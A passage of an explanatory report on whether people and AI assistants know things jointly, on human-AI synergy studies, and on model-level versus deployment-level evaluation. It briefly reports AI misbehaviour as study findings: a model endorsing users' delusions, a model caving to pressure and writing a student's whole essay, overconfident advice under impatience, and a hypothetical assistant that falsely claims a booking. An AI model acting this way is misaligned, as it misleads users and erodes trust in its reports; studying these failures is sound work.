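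The replays still cover only the chatbot's side. After each reply, the test returns to the original transcript, so the user never responds to what the new model said. GPT-5.4 would probably have endorsed fewer of these people's delusions than GPT-4o did, but the replays can't show whether that would have changed what they believed.

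## Whether a person and an AI can know something together

A visitor remembers that a museum was open last Monday. Her AI assistant learns from the museum's website that it opens on alternate Mondays. Neither fact alone is enough to tell whether the museum will be open this Monday, but together they show that it will be shut. Since the visitor and the assistant worked this out between them, perhaps they know it together.

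The visitor might instead have learned about the alternate Mondays from the assistant as she would from a witness, or as she would learn the temperature from a thermometer. The assistant might also be part of her mind, so that her knowledge extends into it. On all three accounts, only the visitor knows that the museum will be shut. She and the assistant know it together only if they form a group that knows it as a group.

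### The credit problem

Suppose instead that the assistant does all the work and the visitor only copies "shut on Monday" into her diary. This raises the credit problem. Virtue theories hold that knowledge is success due to the knower's own ability, and copying three words hardly seems to qualify.

A very strict view of credit would rule out much ordinary knowledge. In 2007, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a man who arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to a famous tower. The passer-by gives perfect directions, and the man believes them. Most people would say he now knows where the tower is, even though the passer-by deserves most of the credit.

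In his 2010 work on cognitive ability, Duncan Pritchard proposed a weaker condition, that a person's own abilities must contribute significantly to her success but need not be its main cause. The man in Chicago can meet this condition, because he asked an adult rather than a small child and would presumably have ignored directions that led into Lake Michigan. A user who copies an answer can meet it too, if she would have rejected a bad one.

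Many users may fall short of even this. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the participants couldn't choose the assistant or the questions. Part of a real user's ability may lie in making those choices well, for example by relying on an assistant for opening hours but not for legal citations.

### The AI as a witness

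In *Collective and extended knowledge*, Faulkner (2022) examines what supports a belief that someone gets from another person's word. One of his examples is the USS Palau, whose eight-man navigation team fixed the ship's position every three minutes in the days before GPS. They took bearings on landmarks, plotted them on a chart and checked the result against the depth of the water. The Head of Navigation then told the captain where the ship was. The captain had his own reasons to believe him, but Faulkner argues that those reasons can't ground the captain's knowledge. Nobody could have known the ship's exact position at that moment without the team's measurements and calculations.

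On one common view, testimony passes this kind of support from a speaker who has it to a listener. An assistant without beliefs would have no knowledge to pass on. But Faulkner argues that a listener can learn from a chain that contains no living knower, using a case from the philosopher Alexander Bird. A scientist publishes a discovery, everyone ignores it, and the scientist and the journal's referees die. Someone then reads the article and understands the result, though not every detail of the argument. She can know the result even though nobody alive knew it before her. In Faulkner's view, her belief only needs the right connection to the evidence and argument in the article.

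An assistant could therefore help inform the visitor without knowing anything itself, as the printed journal did. The museum's staff set the timetable, the website records it, and the assistant leads the visitor to it. An answer from the model's weights is harder to fit into this account. Faulkner requires that someone can at least locate the supporting evidence and recognise it as good enough. People usually can't tell which training texts an answer is based on.

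This account requires little of the visitor. The navigators did nearly all the work that produced the captain's knowledge, and he only had to listen sensibly. But the captain could hold an officer responsible for misleading him. It is less clear whom the visitor could hold responsible, so she may need better evidence that her source is reliable.

### The AI as an instrument

People learn from thermometers without supposing that thermometers have beliefs. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply a version of Goldman's reliabilism to computers. On this theory, someone is justified in accepting a system's output for a task exactly when the system is reliable for that task. The evidence for reliability includes the system's past accuracy, whether it follows the standards of the field, and whether its owners train users,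 watch for errors and announce changes. For the museum assistant, this could mean that it reads official pages rather than forums, and that its owners tell users when a new model replaces the old one.

Unlike a thermometer, which measures one quantity, an assistant answers questions about almost anything. Its reliability about opening hours is little evidence that it is reliable about medical advice. Using an assistant well means knowing which questions it can handle, and a user can deserve credit for that ability.

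Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, sets a higher standard. He accepts that language models can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but he thinks knowledge also requires reflection on the reasons for believing something. Someone who lacks those reasons should at least assess how reliable the source is. The visitor could do this by checking a few of the assistant's answers against museum websites. Hila worries that reliable answers discourage people from doing even this, and so leave their beliefs less justified overall.

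Pritchard gives an example in which reliability isn't enough for knowledge. Temp learns the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that gives random readings. A hidden helper adjusts the heating to match each reading, so Temp's beliefs are always true. According to Pritchard, Temp doesn't know the temperature, because his success has nothing to do with his own abilities. An assistant could create a similar situation by telling a user it had booked her a table when it hadn't, then quickly booking one.

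### Knowledge that extends into the AI

Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) says that humans by nature build thinking systems that include non-biological resources. If the assistant is part of the visitor's mind, as Otto's notebook arguably was part of his, she may know some of what it stores. But this would still be her knowledge rather than the pair's. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* observes that the agent at the centre of an extended system is nearly always an individual human.

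The credit problem is especially awkward here. Kallestrup (2024) notes in *Digitally extended knowledge* that philosophers widely regard knowledge as an achievement, so an account that extends knowledge too far would also credit people with too many achievements. If the visitor knew everything her assistant could retrieve, her knowledge would grow whenever someone updated a web page, even while she slept. Kallestrup considers whether software systems, rather than particular devices, could extend knowledge without extending it too far.

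Faulkner doubts that Otto's notebook extends his beliefs. If reading the address jogs Otto's memory, he already believed it and only needed a prompt. If it doesn't, he has forgotten the address and learns it again, much as he would from a witness. But Faulkner thinks the notebook can extend Otto's knowledge. Otto knew the address when he wrote it down, the notebook preserved this knowledge, and he knows the address again because of what he wrote, which is arguably a way of remembering.

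An assistant can do the same for facts that its user gave it. Suppose the visitor tells her assistant about the alternate Mondays, forgets, and asks about them a month later. She deserves credit for finding out the rule and having it recorded. But if she never knew the rule, the assistant has no knowledge of hers to preserve. People often ask assistants about things they have never known, and for those answers the account adds nothing to the comparison with a witness.

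### Groups and organisations

Goldman's theory of group belief is hard to apply to the visitor and her assistant, because it starts from the beliefs of a group's members, and only the visitor clearly has beliefs.

Faulkner's account of collective knowledge avoids this problem. It requires good evidence for a claim, someone who can find that evidence, and someone who can recognise that it is good enough. The Palau's logbook contained the team's measurements and calculations, so an investigator could have learned the ship's course from it even if the whole crew had died. Faulkner calls this collective knowledge, but he sees no need to say that a collective knows anything.

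The tour company's staff copy opening hours from an assistant into a schedule. If they include the web page and the date with each entry, a new employee can find and judge the evidence. Without these records, the buses may still arrive at the right times, but nobody can find out what supports the schedule. No employee needs to deserve much credit for any one entry. The credit may belong mainly to whoever designed the procedure, or to the company for following it.

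We have some reason to go further than Faulkner and say that the company knows the hours. Unlike a logbook, the company acts on what its records contain, can correct them after a complaint, and is responsible for its mistakes. It also continues to exist after a question is answered. A company that uses an AI system therefore has a better claim to be a knower than a visitor and her phone, but mainly because of its human institutions.

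### Augmentation and synergy

Another argument for joint thinking is based on what people and AI achieve together. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a research assistant that people can interrupt and redirect as it works, described in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*. They report that it scored 31.8 to 50 percentage points higher than competing systems on difficult research problems. They describe human insight and computing power as merging into a "unified cognitive system".

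Such comparisons can measure two different things. If $H$ is the person's score alone, $A$ the AI's score alone and $J$ their joint score, then

$$\text{augmentation} = J - H, \qquad \text{synergy} = J - \max(H, A).$$

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The table shows accuracy in two of them, with gains in percentage points.

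| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The AI helped people spot fake reviews, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In identifying birds, a person and an AI together did better than either did alone.

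Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between average scores by how much individual scores vary. Average augmentation was 0.64, a fairly large effect. Average synergy was −0.23, so the combinations typically did worse than the better of the person and the AI.

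The average combines very different results. Synergy was 0.46 when people working alone did better than the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI did better. In more than 95% of cases a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. Synergy was also negative for choosing between fixed options (−0.27) but positive for creating things such as texts or images (0.19), though the latter could be due to chance.

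These experiments are weak evidence about today's models, which are far stronger than the ones tested. They also exclude tasks that neither the person nor the AI can attempt alone, because each experiment had to report scores for the person alone and the AI alone.

The results may also reflect how little chance people had to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. People typically did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave people this feedback.

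Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the difference was uncertain. When the AI explained its answers, the difference was clearer, and synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may make every answer more convincing until people learn which ones to distrust. However, only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

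### When each corrects the other

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when synergy occurs for yes-or-no decisions. They sort cases by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are right (1) or wrong (0). For example, $p_{101}$ is the share of cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right. The joint score then differs from the two solo scores by

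$$J - A = (p_{101} - p_{010}) + (p_{001} - p_{110}),$$

$$J - H = (p_{011} - p_{100}) + (p_{001} - p_{110}).$$

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. The last bracket covers cases where the final answer differs from one the person and the AI agreed on. If that never happens, synergy requires the person to be right more often than wrong when she overrules the AI, and the AI to be right more often than wrong when she defers to it.

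Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI (simulated in five of the studies) and then made a final decision. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
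| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

The final decisions were better than the doctors' first answers in all seven studies, but only three studies showed synergy. In the colorectal study, the final decisions included 359 more correct answers out of 10,580 than the doctors' first answers did, and 775 more than the AI's. In the inflammation study, they included 21 fewer correct answers out of 4,480 than the AI's.

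All three successes came from studies in which the doctors were better than the AI alone, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. In the four failures, doctors rarely gave up a right answer because of bad advice, but they kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. This lowers accuracy more when the AI is the better judge, because there are then more cases in which the doctor is wrong and the AI is right. This explanation fits the counts better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

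### A separate ability to work with AI

Some people may simply be better than others at using AI. To test this, Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, their model for person $i$, question $j$ and AI model $m$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{right alone}) = \theta_i - b_j, \qquad \operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{right with AI}) = \kappa_i + a_m - b_j,$$

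where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\theta_i$ is the person's ability alone, $\kappa_i$ her ability with AI, $a_m$ the AI's contribution and $b_j$ the difficulty of the question. Suppose two people have $\theta = 0$ and face a question with $b = 0$, so each has an even chance of answering it alone. With an AI that contributes 0.5, someone with $\kappa = 1$ would be right 82% of the time and someone with $\kappa = 0$ only 62%.

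The data came from 667 people who used GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, the same models as in ChatBench. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and Llama raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but the gains are relative to people working alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues would call augmentation. Less able people gained the most, although the most able still had the highest scores.

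According to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, people's ability when working alone was distinct from their ability when working with AI. The evidence for separating the two was about five times its standard error. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but not alone.

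The differences between users' scores with the same model help with the credit problem, because they would be much smaller if users only copied. Since ChatBench's users seemed to improve mostly by adopting the chatbot's answer, much of their ability probably lies in getting a good answer from the model. A user who does this well deserves some credit, even if they then copy the answer.

### From a joint score to a joint knower

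A joint score can be low even when synergy is positive. If a person gets 30% of questions right, an AI 35% and the two together 40%, the synergy is 5 points, but they are still wrong most of the time. Conversely, a person who always defers to a perfect AI will always be right, but there is no synergy because nobody can improve on a perfect AI. Ferrario and colleagues use cases like these to argue that synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable partnership. They call its role "evidential rather than constitutive". A history of synergy is some evidence that a patient, for example, can rely on what a doctor and an AI conclude together, but it doesn't make the doctor and the AI a single knower.

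People and AI systems can achieve synergy without interacting. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) combined people's predictions about neuroscience with those of language models, using a formula that gave more weight to more confident judgements. Adding people's predictions consistently improved the results, even when the people were less accurate than the models. The two sets of predictions could have been made a year apart and combined in a spreadsheet.

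Working with an AI can even reduce what people contribute. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions, many about whether an AI had behaved safely. Groups of three people voting on each answer were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and Sonnet often erred on different questions, so someone who always knew which of them was right would have scored 78.0%.

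In one condition, Sonnet showed people three possible answers with reasons. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, probably because they shared more of its errors. The other kind of help, which used Google's Gemini, had a similar effect. If synergy came from two minds joining, closer contact should have increased it. Keeping people and AI apart wasn't enough to produce synergy either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of setting up a choice between the human and AI answers, and even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone.

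Riedl and Rosas offer a more direct argument for joint achievement. They divide the information that a person $H$ and an AI $A$ carry about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(H,A;Y) = \text{Un}(H) + \text{Un}(A) + \text{Red}(H,A;Y) + \text{Syn}(H,A;Y).$$

Each of the first two parts is information that only one of them has, $\text{Red}$ is information they both have, and $\text{Syn}$ is information available only from both together. The visitor's memory of last Monday and the rule about alternate Mondays roughly illustrate $\text{Syn}$, since she needs both to work out that the museum will be shut. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people improved with AI even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Rosas conclude that some of the information was synergistic, and that people weren't just copying what the AI already had.

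But an AI that fails a question in one wording may answer it in another, as sometimes happened in ChatBench. Riedl and Rosas could still count this as synergy, because the answer appeared only through the interaction. They also count cases where the AI draws out something the person already knew. A photograph that reminds someone of a fact would meet the same definition, though we wouldn't say that the person and the photograph know the fact together.

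Even genuine synergistic information need not belong to a joint knower. If the visitor learns the rule from her assistant, remembers last Monday and concludes for herself that the museum will be shut, she can know this without the assistant or the pair knowing it.

It would be a stronger sign of a joint knower if each partner adapted to the other, as the Palau's navigators did. Riedl and Rosas looked for this in the same data and found that a person's general ability to work with AI explained the results about as well as a model that let the benefit vary with question difficulty. They conclude that only the human was adapting. Their data can't fully separate the human's contribution from the AI's, but the successful pairs look more like people who are good at using a tool than like teams that think together.

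## What each kind of test can show about a deployed system

Before a museum puts an AI assistant on its visitors' phones, it can look up the model's published scores, run its own test of the assistant, or watch people use it. The results can differ widely, so the museum has to decide which of them is good evidence of whether visitors will come away with the right opening hours.

### The same model in two clinical systems

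Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two systems that advise on clinical decisions using the same model. The first passes each question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and returns its first reply. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and known allergies, and wait for the answers, before it recommends anything.

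They write deployed behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the scaffold (including instructions, memory, retrieval, interface and tools), and $C$ is the context, such as who uses the system, for what, and under whose oversight. The two clinical systems have the same $M$ and different scaffolds $S_1$ and $S_2$, and they behave differently:

$$f(M, S_1, C) \neq f(M, S_2, C).$$

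Any score that depends only on $M$ is the same for both systems, so it can't show which is safer. Vishwarupe and colleagues are mainly concerned with alignment, roughly whether a system does what people need and intend, but the argument applies equally well to accuracy.

The argument shows that $M$ doesn't settle $B$, but $M$ could still be a fairly good guide to $B$. We have to measure how good a guide it is. In ChatBench, a model's accuracy when tested alone helped only a little to predict how well people using it would do.

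Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence: the model and its training, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions, and its deployment in a real workflow. They propose that evidence from one level can support claims at that level but gives only an "upper bound" for claims at higher levels. That is wrong if it means a deployed system can't do better than its model does by itself. People using Llama on ChatBench's moral questions did much better than Llama alone, and different software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A deployed system can do better or worse than its model's score on fixed inputs suggests.

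### What 16 benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders rate 16 benchmarks on eight features of interaction to find out what evidence developers usually have. Ratings ran from 0 for a feature the benchmark did not address to 2 for one it explicitly measured. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 ratings.

None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a system helps users check its answers, for example by citing sources or showing how uncertain it is. Only one, τ-bench, even partly assessed whether users can steer how a system reaches its answer. It tests agents that talk to users and call tools under a company's rules.

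Using real conversations doesn't by itself solve the problem. WildBench takes its tasks from more than a million conversations between people and chatbots, but it scores only one reply per task, using a checklist. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote for the better one, got credit for four of the eight features. Arena-Hard, which reuses prompts from Chatbot Arena, got credit for one.

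The audit's finding that none of the 16 benchmarks measures help with checking depends partly on a strict definition. One coder wanted to give some credit to HELM, a large collection of tests, for its measures of explanation, but the final rating was 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users. The finding also depends on which benchmarks were selected. The 16 don't include studies of AI search such as DeepTRACE or *Cited but Not Verified*, which test whether cited pages support an answer, though even those studies don't observe whether readers use the citations to catch mistakes. The audit is therefore good evidence of a gap in widely used general benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the whole field.

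### One instruction, three models

A developer might try to fill this gap by telling the model to help users check its answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out details the model needed. Two coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, rated each transcript from 0 to 2. The table shows the average rating for help with checking, across the twelve incomplete questions.

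| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With the last set of instructions, Claude got the top rating on all twelve questions, while GPT-4o's average didn't change. Llama did best with no special instructions, though the differences in its ratings could be due to chance. The effect of the scaffold $S$ therefore depends on the model $M$, so a developer can't assume that a benefit measured with one model will appear with another.

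Each average comes from only twelve transcripts, and the coders judged the text without any users trying to check anything. It is also puzzling that the instructions had no effect on GPT-4o, because the same paper illustrates the last set with a conversation in which GPT-4o states its confidence, lists its assumptions and suggests a blood test that would settle the question. That conversation wasn't part of the blinded test, but it shows that the model can respond to such instructions. The lack of effect may depend on their exact wording or on the model's settings.

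### Scoring a course of interaction

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, start from a more general description of testing. An evaluation is a procedure

$$E : \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the evidence that the evaluator accepts and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible judgments, such as scores, rankings or a pass and a fail. In a response-level test, the evidence is a single output. In an interactive evaluation, it includes trajectories, which are full records of an interaction, with its messages, tool calls, changes of state and final result. Earlier actions must also affect what happens later, in a way that matters to the judgment.

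This excludes some tests that look interactive. Suppose a tester sends the museum assistant three prepared questions in a fixed order. The second question will be the same however the assistant answers the first, so this is a long response-level test. DelusionEval's replays are similar, because they return to the original transcript after every reply. But if a visitor types "open monday?" and the assistant asks which museum she means, her next message depends on its question. Written reasoning doesn't make a test interactive, and neither does a tool call that is only hidden computation.

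The scoring has to change along with the evidence. Suppose the assistant can also buy tickets, and two test runs end with one valid ticket for Monday. In the first run, the assistant buys it straight away. In the second, it buys three tickets for Sunday, notices the mistake, cancels them for a fee and then buys the right one. A tester who checks only for a Monday ticket will give both runs full marks. Xuan and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome, the process and the risks separately. This would record the unnecessary fee and show that the assistant noticed its own mistake. Knowing that it noticed might reassure a museum that expects some mistakes.

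In one survey of existing interactive benchmarks, most still concentrated on whether the task succeeded, and few measured how well a system recovers from errors. Many testers now collect trajectories but use only the final result.

### The case for isolated tests

Xuan and colleagues think some tests should use fixed questions instead of interaction. With fixed questions, every model receives the same input, so their scores are easy to compare. The tests also take few enough resources to repeat many times, and other researchers can rerun them later. In an interactive test, two assistants may soon be in different situations because one of them asked a better question. The results also depend on details such as how many retries the tester allows and how she resets the system between runs. If the users are simulated, developers can end up tuning an assistant to one simulator's habits.

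Some scientific questions can only be answered by testing a model on its own. Calderon and colleagues found that models had trouble with reversed questions. A search engine would have hidden this, because the models could have looked up the answers. Anyone comparing two training methods also needs to keep everything else the same.

In practice, isolated tests don't always have these advantages, so a high score isn't enough to support even a claim about the model alone. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. One examined 24 leading benchmarks for language models and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing their results. Another described a model that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance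 fell by more than 20% when images containing drains were excluded.

People who prefer isolated tests also object that a system test mixes up the model with the engineering around it. If one museum assistant beats another, the losing assistant may still contain the better model. This is a problem for someone choosing a model, but not for a museum choosing between two finished assistants. The confusion comes from crediting the score to the wrong thing. "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's own features for long conversations" is a clear claim about a system. If a report leaves out those features, readers will naturally give the model all the credit. A company makes the reverse mistake when it advertises a product with a score that its model earned in different software. Whoever reports a score should say which model and software produced it.

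A company that already tracks how people use its product may still need a benchmark for the whole system. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, return visits and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether users could check what it told them. A visitor who finds the museum shut may never report it, and the app will have recorded a quick and successful conversation.

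### Testing people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests can directly measure whether a system is helpful and whether people can understand it. They also hope to shift developers' attention from replacing people to augmenting them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, similarly argue that tests of autonomous, superhuman performance push AI development in the wrong direction.

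The first argument is about what a test score can show, and the second is about what developers will build if they compete for high scores. A company that wants to automate a job completely could reject the second argument and still accept that only a test with people shows how well people do with its product.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CentaurEval*, applied the idea to programming. Their 45 participants, all computer science students or recent graduates, each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4. They had up to an hour per task. The AI also worked by itself on 450 tasks of the same kinds. In one version it had no help, and in another a researcher stepped in only when the procedure broke down and gave no hints about the task.

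| Who did the task | Passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| AI with procedural help | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Person with AI | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

People passed about 12 percentage points more tasks with the AI than without it. This counts as synergy as well as augmentation because people alone did better than the AI alone. The gain was about 7 points on easy tasks and 17 on hard ones. In a questionnaire, 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested.

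The AI alone scored very low largely because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They accepted a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of the examples and each of several other models solved at most 10%. They also added tedious work to slow down people working without an AI. The study therefore shows that people and AI can succeed together on tasks selected to be hard for each alone, but not how often such tasks come up in ordinary programming. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect better ones to solve some of the tasks without help. People could then add nothing on those tasks, or even get in the way.

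*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this kind of selection by using 322 completed jobs that clients had already paid for on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and the same criteria can be used to mark work by an AI alone or with human help. These jobs are more realistic, but they are deliberately simple and well defined, which leaves out much of what makes real projects difficult.

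### Simulated users who push back

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) set out to cover far more kinds of behaviour than a study with real participants could. They defined 809 behaviours, 460 desirable and 349 harmful, and wrote scenarios to bring out each one. Another model played the user for up to six turns, following a plan that put pressure on the model being tested. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations, which an AI judge scored.

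The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay.

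A test of final answers would miss some of these failures. A simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether to move to another city for a job. The model first compared the pros and cons. When the user grew impatient, it replied "Turn down this offer", then wrote that it had sounded too certain and went back to the comparison. Its last reply was reasonable, but a real person might have acted on the earlier advice to turn down the job.

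Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that ImpactBench measures behaviour that might affect people, rather than its effects on them, and that encouraging someone to think for herself doesn't show that she becomes more independent. Because the simulated users pressed hard, the failure rates don't estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The judge matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases used to check it. The researchers tested models through the interfaces that companies provide for developers, so the results may not apply to finished products with their own instructions, memory and safeguards. In terms of $B = f(M, S, C)$, ImpactBench compares many models with very little scaffold, in a simulated and unusually demanding context.

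### Official tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has a programme that combines three levels of testing, described in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). Model testing checks whether a system has the abilities its developer claims, red teaming has people try to make it fail, and field testing looks at how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The evaluators used annotated conversations and the testers' questionnaire answers.

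Even the first level tests an application rather than a bare model. Following the same task through all three levels can show where a problem appears. If the museum assistant passed the first level but failed the third, the cause would probably be how visitors use it. The pilot was small, and NIST was still working on how to measure the uncertainty of its results. The programme is continuing, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations.

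NIST also still tests models in isolation. In July 2026 it launched a separate, voluntary programme that runs models on data their developers have never seen, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Keeping the data secret reduces the risk of leaked answers. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for models and systems, and Eriksson and colleagues explain that benchmarks have a part in both. Benchmarks help to decide whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risks". They are also expected to help show that high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, are accurate, robust and secure. A museum assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

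A company that builds a recruitment system on someone else's model chooses its own instructions, data and interface, so the model developer's published benchmark scores are weak evidence of how accurately the finished system sorts applications. Eriksson and colleagues criticise the habit of testing once and treating the result as lasting. This is a particular problem for systems, because a company can change the instructions, data or interface at any time without changing the model.

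### A crossed test for the museum assistant

A tester can combine these approaches by testing the assistant in all four combinations of tools on or off and user present or absent. Suppose she prepares 200 questions about museum opening hours and confirms the answers with the museums. In the two conditions without a user, the assistant receives each question in full. In the other two, she randomly assigns recruited visitors to a version of the assistant with or without search. They read a description of a planned trip, put it away, consult the assistant on a phone and write down when they think the museum is open. The accuracies in the table are invented.

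| Condition | Accuracy | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No user, tools off | 60% | A claim about how well the model, with these instructions, recalls opening hours when it gets a complete question |
| No user, tools on | 85% | A claim about how well the whole assistant answers complete questions |
| User present, tools off | 50% | A claim about how well visitors would do if the search engine failed |
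| User present, tools on | 65% | A claim about how well visitors like these do with the assistant as the museum would release it |

The first condition is the right one for comparing the recall of two models, provided that both have the same scaffold. It is a poor guide to the last condition, which comes closest to what the museum wants to know. The third may seem pointless, since nobody plans to release an assistant without search, but the tester needs it to find out how much search helps visitors. The gain from tools is 25 percentage points without users and 15 with them, and the difference between these gains is

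$$(65 - 50) - (85 - 60) = -10.$$

Search raises accuracy by 10 points less with real visitors than in the test with complete questions. Trajectories can help explain why, perhaps by showing that many visitors don't name the museum and the assistant then looks up the wrong one. If the tester instructed the assistant to ask which museum the visitor means, accuracy with visitors might rise from 65% to 75%. The score without users would stay at 85%, because the prepared questions always name the museum. A developer who ran only the first two conditions would conclude that the instruction was useless.

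The conditions with users need many answers. With 1,000 answers in each, the 15-point gain would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With 90 in each, as in CentaurEval's conditions with people, the margin would be about 14 points, so the tester could hardly tell the gain from zero. The real margins would probably be somewhat wider, because answers from the same visitor tend to be alike.

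She should also include a group of visitors who plan the trip with whatever they normally use instead of the assistant. If 70% of them get the hours right, the assistant makes visitors slightly worse off, even though it is much better than nothing. Bean and colleagues included a similar comparison group in their medical study.

The same test can measure whether the assistant helps visitors check its answers, which the 16 benchmarks did not measure. The tester gives the assistant a closed collection of saved pages and makes some of them out of date. She then counts how many visitors open the cited page, notice its date and reject the wrong answer. If showing the date beside each answer raises that number without making visitors reject more right answers, it helps them check. Coders who only read transcripts, as in the study by Vishwarupe and colleagues, could only say that the date looks helpful.

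Even the last condition differs from deployment, because the recruits know they are in a study and have been told what to find out. Actual visitors may be in a hurry, have a poor connection or write in a language that nobody tested. After release, the museum could ask a sample of visitors at the door what the assistant told them, but this would miss people who stayed at home because the assistant wrongly said the museum was closed.

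### Reporting the result

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a short form with six entries to accompany any claim about alignment. The form also works for claims about accuracy. For the last condition, the museum's tester might fill it in like this.

| Entry | Museum assistant |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Interaction, with recruited visitors |
| Evidence about the model | 60% on complete questions, tools off |
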